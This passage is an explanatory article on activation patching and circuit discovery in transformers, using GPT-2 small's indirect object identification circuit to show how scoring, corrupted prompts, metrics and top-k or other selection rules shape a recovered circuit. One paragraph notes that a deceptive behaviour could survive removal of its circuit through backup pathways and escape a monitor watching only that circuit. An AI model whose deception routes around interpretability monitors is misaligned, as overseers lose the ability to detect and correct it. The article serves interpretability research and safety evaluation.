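# Activation patching and top-k circuit selection: why a recovered circuit may not be the model's mechanism

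## What a circuit is, and the example most studies use

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. Much of the work on language models looks for *circuits*, which are sets of parts that researchers propose carry out one behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. Researchers usually search for a circuit with activation patching. They run the network on one input, give a single internal part the value it takes on another input, and measure how much the output changes. Repeating this for every part gives each one a score. Many studies then keep the k highest-scoring parts (top-k selection) and present them as the circuit.

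A circuit from this procedure often reproduces the behaviour quite well on its own. This does not establish that the intact network produces the behaviour in the same way, which is harder to determine.

### Components and the sum they share

These networks are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and an MLP block, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

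For circuits, what matters most is how the layers connect. No layer replaces the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and describe it as a channel that does no processing of its own. If $x_0$ is the starting vector, $h_{k,j}$ the output of head $j$ in layer $k$, and $m_k$ the output of that layer's MLP block, then after $\ell$ layers the stream holds

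$$x_\ell = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_j h_{k,j} + m_k\Big).$$

The model converts the final sum into one number per vocabulary word, called the word's logit. A higher logit means a higher probability that the word comes next.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 as a separate term, regardless of what the layers between them add. Researchers can therefore draw a transformer as a graph with an edge from each component to every later one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. The number is so high partly because each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The queries and keys together determine which positions the head draws on, and the values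 determine what it carries over. Researchers can also make the graph finer by using single neurons as nodes or giving each token position its own node.

The sum also lets information bypass any component, because later layers still receive what earlier components added. When a researcher changes one component's output, the rest of the sum stays the same, and later components respond to the mixture of changed and unchanged outputs.

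A circuit is a subgraph of the model, a set of components or edges that together are responsible for a behaviour. To run a circuit on its own, researchers run the whole model but ablate the components or edges outside the circuit, which means overwriting their outputs with values that carry no information about the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that such work typically claims only that the circuit is sufficient, not that it is the smallest sufficient one. A circuit is meant to describe the model's *mechanism*, which is the computation the intact model performs when it produces the behaviour.

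### Indirect object identification

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the field and uses it to check whether algorithms recover the right heads and not merely a high-scoring set. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) considers the IOI circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model because people worked it out by hand and assigned a role to each group of heads.

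Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour with the *logit difference*, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the model gives the right name the higher logit. Over 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and it was positive 99.3% of the time.

Patching also needs a second prompt to take values from. The *clean prompt* calls for the behaviour, and the *corrupted prompt* is a copy in which the relevant information is missing or different. For IOI, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence template but put in three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a bottle to". No name repeats, so there is no right answer.

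The choice of corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can find. If the corrupted prompt repeated "Mary" instead of "John", a head that detected only that some name had occurred twice would give the same output on both prompts, and swapping that output between them would change nothing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, say that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

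Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average output over three-name prompts of the same template. They had tried setting outputs to zero, but the results were noisy. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a head's usual average output.

### The 26 heads

A person could solve IOI by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and answering with the one that is left. Wang and colleagues propose a circuit that does roughly this with 26 of the model's 144 heads, divided into seven groups.

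| Group | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to" |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same job by another route, using what the previous-token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
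| Name mover | 3 | At the end of the prompt, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do not normally supply the answer, but take over when the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the output. They first identified the heads that change the logits directly, then the heads that feed those, and so on, each time swapping in corrupted values along one path through the graph. For most groups, they also tested the proposed role separately. The name movers' attention to the indirect object averaged 59%. To test whether these heads copy names in general, they simulated full attention to a name. That name was among the top five logits in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

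Wang and colleagues also found that the S-inhibition heads pass on both which name to avoid and which position to avoid, and that the position signal has the larger effect. They tested this by feeding the heads values from prompts in which only one of the two signals was inverted. Inverting the name signal reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Inverting the position signal reduced it to −0.99, which means the model then preferred "John".

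Some of the labels in the table are approximate. Wang and colleagues call two of the four induction heads and one of the three duplicate-token heads "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are unclear. The circuit also covers only attention heads. All MLP blocks stay in place throughout, and they affect the output, since ablating every MLP block after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1. GPT-2 small is also tiny by present standards. A brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, again turned up a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

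Unlike the rest of the circuit, the backup name movers were found only by ablating a whole group of heads. Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. They expected the behaviour to break, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. When they repeated their search on the ablated model, heads that had contributed little before were now compensating for the loss, and the eight strongest became the backup group. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that such group-by-group searches, which rely on prior guesses about each head's role, do not scale and are no longer standard. Most current methods score components or edges one by one.

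### How researchers judge a circuit

The most common test is *faithfulness*: ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues reported it as a plain difference. Their circuit's logit difference fell short of the full model's by 0.46, so it kept 87% of 3.56. Later work often uses a normalised version, which Mueller and colleagues write as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

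Here $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the full model, $C$ the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the IOI circuit by patching in values from a three-name prompt instead of averages. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, and ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. The circuit therefore keeps 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24 of a possible 3.68, so $f$ is about 0.61. The same 26 heads scored 87% in the original paper, so the score depends on how one measures it.

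Wang and colleagues added two criteria, *completeness* and *minimality*. A complete circuit contains everything that contributes, so damaging its parts impairs the circuit and the full model equally. In a minimal circuit, every part makes a real difference, at least once some other parts are removed.

They wanted more than faithfulness because a model could run two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who found only one would measure perfect faithfulness but describe only half of what the model does. Something similar happened with IOI. Wang and colleagues also tested a 13-head circuit without the backups or the negative name movers. Its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But when they ablated groups of heads from both the model and the small circuit, the model's performance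 fell far less, because it still had components that the small circuit lacked.

A circuit can reproduce a model's output without being how the model produces it. It may leave out components that contribute, or it may be one of several sets of components that pass the same test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines the second case as two different circuits that are both faithful to within the same tolerance and, in the strong case, share few of their edges. Top-k selection returns one set of components, and a good faithfulness score for that set does not rule out either problem.

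The difference has practical consequences, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes several of them. Someone who edits a model to remove the circuit for deceptive behaviour may report success even though a backup pathway has taken over. A monitor that watches only that circuit could miss the behaviour when it runs through other components. Finding no deception circuit among the top-scoring tenth of a model's components and edges is also little reason to trust the model, because it reveals little about the other nine tenths.

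## How activation patching scores one component

A patching experiment takes three runs of the model, also called forward passes:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those outputs too.
3. Run it again on one of the two prompts, but overwrite one component's output with the value stored from the other prompt.

Suppose the component is an attention head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11. In the third run, everything before layer 9 computes what it did in the first run. The researcher then swaps the head's output, which changes one term in the residual stream, and later components recompute their outputs from the altered sum. The change in the logit difference therefore combines the head's direct effect on the logits with its indirect effect through later components. Path patching, the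 variant that Wang and colleagues used to trace the IOI circuit, separates these effects by letting the new value reach only chosen targets.

Researchers can reuse the first two runs for every component, but they must repeat the third for each one. Scoring every attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair, and scoring every edge takes about 32,000, so many methods estimate the scores from gradients instead.

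### Noising and denoising

The third run can go in either direction. *Noising* puts a corrupted value into the clean run and measures how far the logit difference falls. *Denoising* puts a clean value into the corrupted run and measures how far it recovers.

Let $p$ be the clean prompt, $p'$ the corrupted prompt and $h(p)$ the component's output on $p$. Let $Y(p)$ be the model's logit difference on $p$, and $Y(p, h(p'))$ the logit difference when the model runs on $p$ but the component has its output from $p'$. Then

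$$\text{noising effect} = Y(p) - Y(p, h(p')),$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(p', h(p)) - Y(p').$$

Many papers call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE), and some call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE), but usage varies. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect matches what they call the PIE.

Here are both effects for one head on one IOI prompt pair, with invented numbers. The logit difference in every row is the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit, even though the corrupted prompt contains neither name.

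| Run | Prompt | Source of the head's output | Logit difference (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Mary and John … John | Clean prompt | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | Alice and Bob … Charlie | Corrupted prompt | 0.1 |
| Noising | Mary and John … John | Corrupted prompt | 2.7 |
| Denoising | Alice and Bob … Charlie | Clean prompt | 1.8 |

The noising effect is 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8, and the denoising effect is 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7. Researchers often divide these effects by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) does this for denoising, so a score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The gap here is 3.4, so denoising the head restores 50% of it and noising the head removes 24%.

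The denoising and noising effects of a real head can differ much more than this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects over 1,000 prompt pairs of the same kind. For the name mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), the denoising effect was 2.58 and the noising effect was 0.29. For the S-inhibition head 8.6, the denoising effect was −0.02 and the noising effect was 1.21.

The heads' roles explain some of this. Head 9.9 copies "Mary" to the output, so its clean output raises the logit of "Mary" even in a run about Alice and Bob. Head 8.6 turns the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Restoring it in the corrupted run gains nothing, because the name movers have no "Mary" to copy there. In the clean run, the name movers are more likely to copy "John" without a proper signal from head 8.6. The gap between a component's two scores is its *interaction*, the part of its effect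 that depends on the state of the other components.

### Necessary or sufficient, given the rest of the run

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other, and both depend on which run the researcher patches. During noising, the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, so a component can look unnecessary because others can compensate for it. During denoising, the rest of the model runs on the corrupted prompt, so a component can look useless because it lacks the inputs or supporting components it normally depends on.

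They illustrate the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron that receives both words raises the logit of "Prize". When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising picks out the head, the neuron and the vectors for both input words, while denoising picks out only the neuron.

The neuron's stored value, though, comes from a run in which the head and both input words were intact, so restoring it brings back the result of everything upstream. A high denoising score shows that enough of the relevant information passes through a component, but it is only weak evidence of where the model computed that information.

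"Necessary" also overstates most noising results. In the invented example, noising the head reduces the margin in favor of "Mary" by 0.8, from 3.5 to 2.7, which is still wide.

### The corrupted prompt

Patching can only detect components whose output differs between the two prompts, so which components it can detect depends on the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corrupted prompts for IOI. The table below adapts them to a clean prompt of the form "Mary and John … John", where the answer is the first name in the sentence.

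| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is "John", now the second name | Which name is the answer, and where it stands |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is "John", still the first name | Which name is the answer, but not where it stands |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name repeats | Whatever depends on the repetition |
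| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All names change and none repeats | Ideally, everything relevant to the task |

The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects which heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda denoised each head of GPT-2 small over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average head's. They detected one of the three name movers when they changed the second "John" to "Mary", but almost every variant of the method detected all three when they instead changed the two names in the first clause. Vaidvanathan and colleagues saw a similar change with noising. With three-name corrupted prompts, induction head 5.5 has the second-highest score of all 144 heads, but with swapped names, it and the other three induction heads fall out of the top 26.

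Instead of writing a second prompt, some researchers corrupt the original by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. This is convenient when no natural substitute exists, but it gives the model inputs unlike any it received in training. Zhang and Nanda found signs that this disrupts more than the intended information. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the indirect object. After a name swap, they behaved the same way with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they split their attention, with 26% to one name and 21% to the other, and restoring the S-inhibition heads no longer repaired it. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, the peak MLP score was two to five times as high with noise as with word substitution. Zhang and Nanda recommend substitution wherever possible, though they do not call the noise results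 illusory.

Making a narrow change to the prompt helps identify what a single component tracks. A broad change is better suited to a final check on a whole circuit, because it varies everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### The output metric

Most IOI studies use the logit difference, partly because components add their outputs to the residual stream. A component that favours "Mary" by one logit contributes about the same amount whatever the others do, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends heavily on how probable "Mary" already was. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The logit difference also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that only predicts that a name comes next.

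Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, only slightly more than the drop of about 0.027 needed for detection. The negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022 and went undetected. With three-name prompts, the starting probability was 0.0005, and the metric missed both negative name movers, while the logit difference found them.

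The logit difference can mislead too, because it rises when the "Mary" logit rises or the "John" logit falls. If the corrupted prompt makes "John" the right answer, the model starts with a high "John" logit, and a patch that only damages the model will lower that logit and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals this. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved. It detects both harmful and helpful components, as well as changes unrelated to the two names.

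### Token positions and averages

A head produces an output at every token, so researchers have to decide whether to swap all of its outputs or only one. Swapping all of them captures the head's effect wherever it acts, but also disrupts anything unrelated it does elsewhere in the sentence. Swapping one shows where the head matters. For instance, the duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", and the name movers act at the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues treated each combination of head and position as its own node, and their 26-head circuit contains 1.1% of these nodes. Swapping at individual positions also requires prompts that line up token by token, so IOI studies use names that are a single token long.

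The choices also affect one another. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, five neighbouring layers at a time, on prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in". The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. A researcher using probability would have much more reason to conclude that the model recalls the fact at the subject's last token.

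Finally, a published score is nearly always an average over many prompts, which can hide variation between them. For 22 of the 26 IOI heads, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that the denoising effect varied from prompt to prompt by more than its average size. The effect for name mover 10.0 averages 0.82, and the reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.05. With 1,000 pairs the average is precise to within 0.07, but it is a poor guide to the effect on any single prompt. A head that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half could average zero and look irrelevant.

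### Zero, mean or resampled values

Noising does not strictly need a corrupted prompt, because a researcher can overwrite the component's output with another value. Three replacement values are common, and each removes something different.

Zero ablation takes out everything the component supplies, including any constant amount that later components rely on.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays the same. Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name prompts because an average over IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, which is part of the information the task requires. They averaged within each sentence template because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, so averaging across templates would have removed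 grammatical information as well as the names.

The average of a component's outputs may also be a value that the component never produces. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of outputs that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre. If a component represented the days of the week as seven points on a circle, its mean output would not represent any day.

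Resampling replaces the component's output with its actual output on another prompt, as in the noising formula above. Later components then receive the kind of value they normally receive, although its combination with the rest of the clean run may still be unusual. Researchers need suitable second prompts, and the score depends on which ones they draw. Resampling also leaves in place anything the two prompts share, so it can give a completely different score from zero ablation.

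### Twelve neurons that looked important

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives a clear example of such a disagreement. Yavuz tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, on ten questions about capital cities with two options each, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", and measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other.

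Yavuz looked for MLP neurons in two layers that lowered the margin when set to zero at the last token of the prompt. He took the six with the largest measured effects and added the next six according to a gradient estimate. Zeroing all twelve cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers as a control barely changed it. Zeroing the selected group also lowered the margin on rephrased questions, and cut it by 24% on ten new ones. The same neuron had the largest effect for every question, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

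The twelve neurons don't appear to hold the model's knowledge of capitals, or even its choice between the two letters, although the evidence above might suggest that they do. Yavuz replaced their values with the values the same neurons took on other capital questions, and the margin barely moved. It changed by 0% when the other question had the same correct letter and by 1% when it had the opposite one. Using the average over other questions had no effect either.

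The neurons' activations explain why. Their typical size was 2.53, but they typically differed from their average by only 0.12 from one question to another. Setting a neuron to zero thus changed its activation about twenty times as much as giving it the value from another question. The model's margin depends on the presence of this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no sign that the signal carries information specific to Paris.

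The random-neuron control could not have revealed this, because it compares different neurons under the same intervention. It rules out the possibility that zeroing any twelve neurons would do similar damage. But Yavuz picked the twelve because zeroing them did damage, which favors neurons with a large, steady output that later layers rely on, whether or not they carry any information about the question. Exposing the problem required keeping the same neurons and changing the replacement values. Yavuz calls the random control "necessary but not sufficient" and recommends a second control that uses values from other inputs as the replacement.

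The study is small, with ten questions for discovery, ten for testing, and one random group per question, and it intervenes only at the last token. It also doesn't show that the neurons are irrelevant. All the replacement values came from capital questions in the same format, so they would preserve any signal those questions share, such as one indicating that the answer should be a letter. Testing for a shared signal would require replacement values from a different kind of prompt.

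### What one result supports

Both of Yavuz's measurements are correct. Setting the twelve neurons to zero lowers the margin on these questions, and replacing their values with those from another question does not. The measurements conflict only if someone reduces each one to a claim about whether the neurons matter.

A patching score is causal evidence, since the researcher changed the component and observed what followed, but it supports only a narrow claim. For head 8.6, the claim is that replacing the head's output at every position with its output on a three-name prompt lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by an average of 1.21 on prompts from the IOI templates. A researcher using different prompts or a different replacement would have to measure again. The score also does not show what the head computes, which takes separate tests like those Wang and colleagues ran on the name movers.

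## Turning scores into a circuit by top-k selection

To find a circuit, researchers compute a patching score for every edge in the model, then choose which edges to keep. Most work on circuit discovery tries to improve the scores, but the selection rule also matters, because different rules can produce different circuits from the same scores.

### Scoring every edge at once

Exact patching takes one run per edge and prompt pair, so it quickly requires too much compute. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so scoring them all over 1,000 prompt pairs takes more than 32 million runs. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta, has about 3.9 million edges, and each run takes roughly a hundred times as much compute as one on GPT-2 small.

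*Attribution patching*, a shortcut Nanda proposed in *Attribution Patching*, estimates the scores from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a value inside the network changes slightly. If patching changes an edge's value only a little, multiplying that change by the gradient should approximate the patch's effect on the output.

Let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be component $u$'s outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. The edge from $u$ to a later component $v$ carries this output into $v$'s input. Write $Y(z)$ for the logit difference in the clean run when this edge carries $z$ and nothing else is patched. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

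$$Y(z'_u) \approx Y(z_u) + (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v Y.$$

Here $\nabla_v Y$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to $v$'s input. It serves for every edge into $v$, because the input is a sum and a small change to any one term has the same effect as that change to the total. Rearranging gives an estimate of the noising effect:

$$s(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \nabla_v Y \approx Y(z_u) - Y(z'_u).$$

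A positive score means the edge helps the right answer. Two forward passes supply all the outputs and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, so scoring each edge takes only a dot product. Nanda estimated that scoring each head of GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt would be about 30,000 times faster this way. He took the gradient in the corrupted run, which estimates the denoising effect. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced the edge version above, called *edge attribution patching* (EAP).

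### Where a single gradient fails

The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose an edge carries a single number $a$, which is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference is $Y(a) = 3(1 - e^{-a})$. This curve rises steeply near 0 and is almost flat by 4. Patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 2.95 to 0. But the gradient at 4 is only 0.055, so EAP estimates an effect of 4 × 0.055 = 0.22 and could rank this edge far too low.

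Hanna and colleagues addressed this with *EAP-IG* (EAP with integrated gradients), which averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In the example, that means sampling the slope along the curve:

| Method | Where it takes the gradient | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | $a = 4$ | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | $a = 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2, 4$ | 1.92 |
| EAP-IG, 50 steps | 50 evenly spaced points | 2.83 |
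| Exact patching | No gradient needed | 2.95 |

In a real model, EAP-IG blends the two prompts' input vectors, $x$ and $x'$, and runs the network on each blend:

$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v Y\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

EAP-IG changes the input, which shifts every component, whereas exact patching changes one edge and leaves the rest of the run clean. More steps therefore don't always bring the score closer to the exact one, though they do in the example. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, but its scores correlated better with the exact scores, and it was generally better at picking out the top 50 or so edges. Five steps were enough, and averaging the gradients from just the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well on five of six tasks.

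A single gradient can also overestimate an edge's effect. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching on a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, because exact patching required too much compute on GPT-2 small. The scores correlated weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP tended to overestimate effects by about a factor of two. EAP also fails completely if the metric is the KL divergence from the full model, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unpatched run, so every gradient is zero. EAP-IG mostly takes its gradients on blended inputs, where they are not zero.

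Underestimates do more harm when researchers use the scores to decide what to examine. Nanda recommended attribution patching for drawing up a shortlist to check with exact patching, and considered false negatives worse than false positives. Researchers never check an important edge that is left off the shortlist. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of failure that cause significant false negatives, and adjusted the method to reduce them. EAP takes the top-ranked edges as the circuit without checking them by exact patching.

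### What top-k selection maximises

Syed and colleagues sort the edges by absolute score and keep the first $k$. If $s_e$ is the score of edge $e$, this solves

$$C_k = \arg\max_{|C| \le k} \sum_{e \in C} |s_e|.$$

Top-k selection returns the k edges with the largest total score, which may not be the k edges that best reproduce the behaviour. Each score estimates what happens when one edge takes its corrupted value and all the others stay clean. But running a 1,000-edge circuit in GPT-2 small corrupts the other 31,491 edges at the same time. The separate scores would predict the outcome if the edges' effects added up, but the procedure doesn't check that they do.

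Choosing edges by their exact patching scores does not always produce the most faithful circuit. Hanna and colleagues built circuits from exact scores as well as from both estimates. On IOI, the faithfulness of circuits from exact scores soon passed 0.8, while that of circuits from EAP and EAP-IG with the logit difference levelled off at 0.6. But on a task that asks for a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful 2,000-edge circuit, while circuits from exact scores did not reach full faithfulness. They caution that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well because it omitted important heads that work against the right answer.

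Edges can be ranked by absolute or signed score. Ranking by absolute value treats an edge that lowers the logit difference by 1 the same as one that raises it by 1. This makes sense if the aim is to describe everything the model does, since the negative name movers are part of how GPT-2 small handles IOI. Ranking by signed score gives a circuit that performs better but leaves such heads out.

However, ranking edges by absolute score can produce small circuits that perform very badly. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) gave GPT-2 small further ordinary training on web text. On IOI, the model's top 32 EAP-IG edges had a faithfulness of −1.08, much worse than the score of zero from corrupting every edge. Faithfulness did not rise above zero until the circuit had 128 edges. Elimadi suspects that the absolute ranking let in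 edges with negative effects.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) uses validation data to choose between signed and absolute scores for each method.

### Edges that lead nowhere

The k highest-scoring edges don't always form a connected graph. An edge can lead into a component that has no outgoing edges in the circuit, in which case the edge has no effect on the answer. An edge can also start from a component whose inputs are all corrupted, in which case it carries only the corrupted value. Researchers usually delete both kinds of edge, then repeat the check because each deletion can leave other edges disconnected.

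Hanna and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement, where the model completes "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. In that test, this pruning removed every edge from EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges, and cut its 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges. The behaviour needs the edge from the input to the first MLP block, but EAP had scored that edge too low.

A *greedy* search avoids some of this waste by building the circuit backwards from the output. At each step it adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. Every edge then has a route to the output, but not necessarily from the input, so some pruning is still needed. Hanna and colleagues found that this gave more faithful circuits than plain top-k. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also builds its EAP-IG circuits backwards from the output, using absolute scores, and then removes disconnected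 parts.

The greedy search can still miss the best connected circuit. Take a small invented graph with two routes from input to output. The route through A and B has edges scoring 5, 1 and 2, and the route through C has edges scoring 3 and 4. With a budget of three edges, the rules choose as follows:

| Rule | Edges chosen | Left after pruning | Total score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | input→A, C→output, input→C | input→C→output | 7 |
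| Greedy | C→output, input→C, B→output | input→C→output | 7 |
| Best connected circuit | input→A, A→B, B→output | input→A→B→output | 8 |

Top-k selects the edge into A but not the weak edge that continues the route. The greedy search starts at the output, where the route through C looks better. An *integer program*, which optimises over yes-or-no choices, can compare whole routes and find the highest-scoring connected circuit. *MINAR* (2026) also avoids dead-end edges, by assembling its circuits from complete input-to-output paths. Top-k, greedy search and the integer program all use the same separate edge scores, so none of them establishes which route carries the behaviour.

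### Methods that test edges in context

ACDC, the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced, does not rank the edges first. It starts with the full model and works from the output back to the input. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time:

1. Give the edge its corrupted value, along with every edge already removed.
2. Measure the KL divergence between this reduced model's predictions and the full model's.
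3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold, $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, put it back.

Each test therefore depends on which edges were removed earlier. If two edges can replace each other, ACDC may remove the one it tests first and keep the other, so the outcome can depend on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC recovered the negative name movers only with a very low threshold, and not at all when it used the logit difference as its metric.

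ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for every edge. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports ACDC times of 3.4 to 5.9 hours on its two smallest graphs and does not try ACDC on larger ones.

*Edge Pruning*, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, chooses all the edges together. It gives each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the clean-prompt signal $y_j$ with the corrupted one $\tilde{y}_j$:

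$$\text{input to } i = \sum_{j} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big).$$

The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once to keep the KL divergence from the full model low while removing as many edges as the researcher has targeted. A cutoff then converts each mask into a decision to keep or remove its edge.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI using 200 training examples. Each circuit left out 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. Lower KL divergence is better, and choosing at random between the two names would give about 0.69.

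| Method | KL divergence from the full model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP with top-k | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Edge Pruning has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the measure in the table. But it also did best on the logit difference, and the test prompts were separate from the training prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* likewise reports that methods that choose edges jointly tend to outperform heuristic ones.

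Syed and colleagues had judged EAP more favourably, finding that it beat ACDC on two of three tasks. They measured how well each method recovered circuits that people had found by hand, not how well the recovered circuits reproduced the model's output. Hanna and colleagues found that these two measures can differ widely, since the smallest EAP circuit to include 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.

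The methods differ in what they optimise and in how the researcher controls the size of the circuit:

| Method | What it optimises | What controls the size |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | Total of the separate scores | k |
| Greedy | The best score among edges it can attach next | k, before pruning |
| Integer program | Total score of a connected circuit | An upper limit k |
| ACDC | No overall objective; limits the harm from each removal | The threshold $\tau$ |
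| Edge Pruning | Match between the whole circuit's output and the model's | A sparsity target |

Only Edge Pruning directly optimises the behaviour of the chosen set. However, Bhaskar and colleagues warn that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the full model's computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues add that mask-based methods have their own settings, such as the learning rate and the masks' starting values.

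### How much the selection rule matters

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept EAP-IG's scoring method and tested three changes to the selection on GPT-2 small and two other small models.

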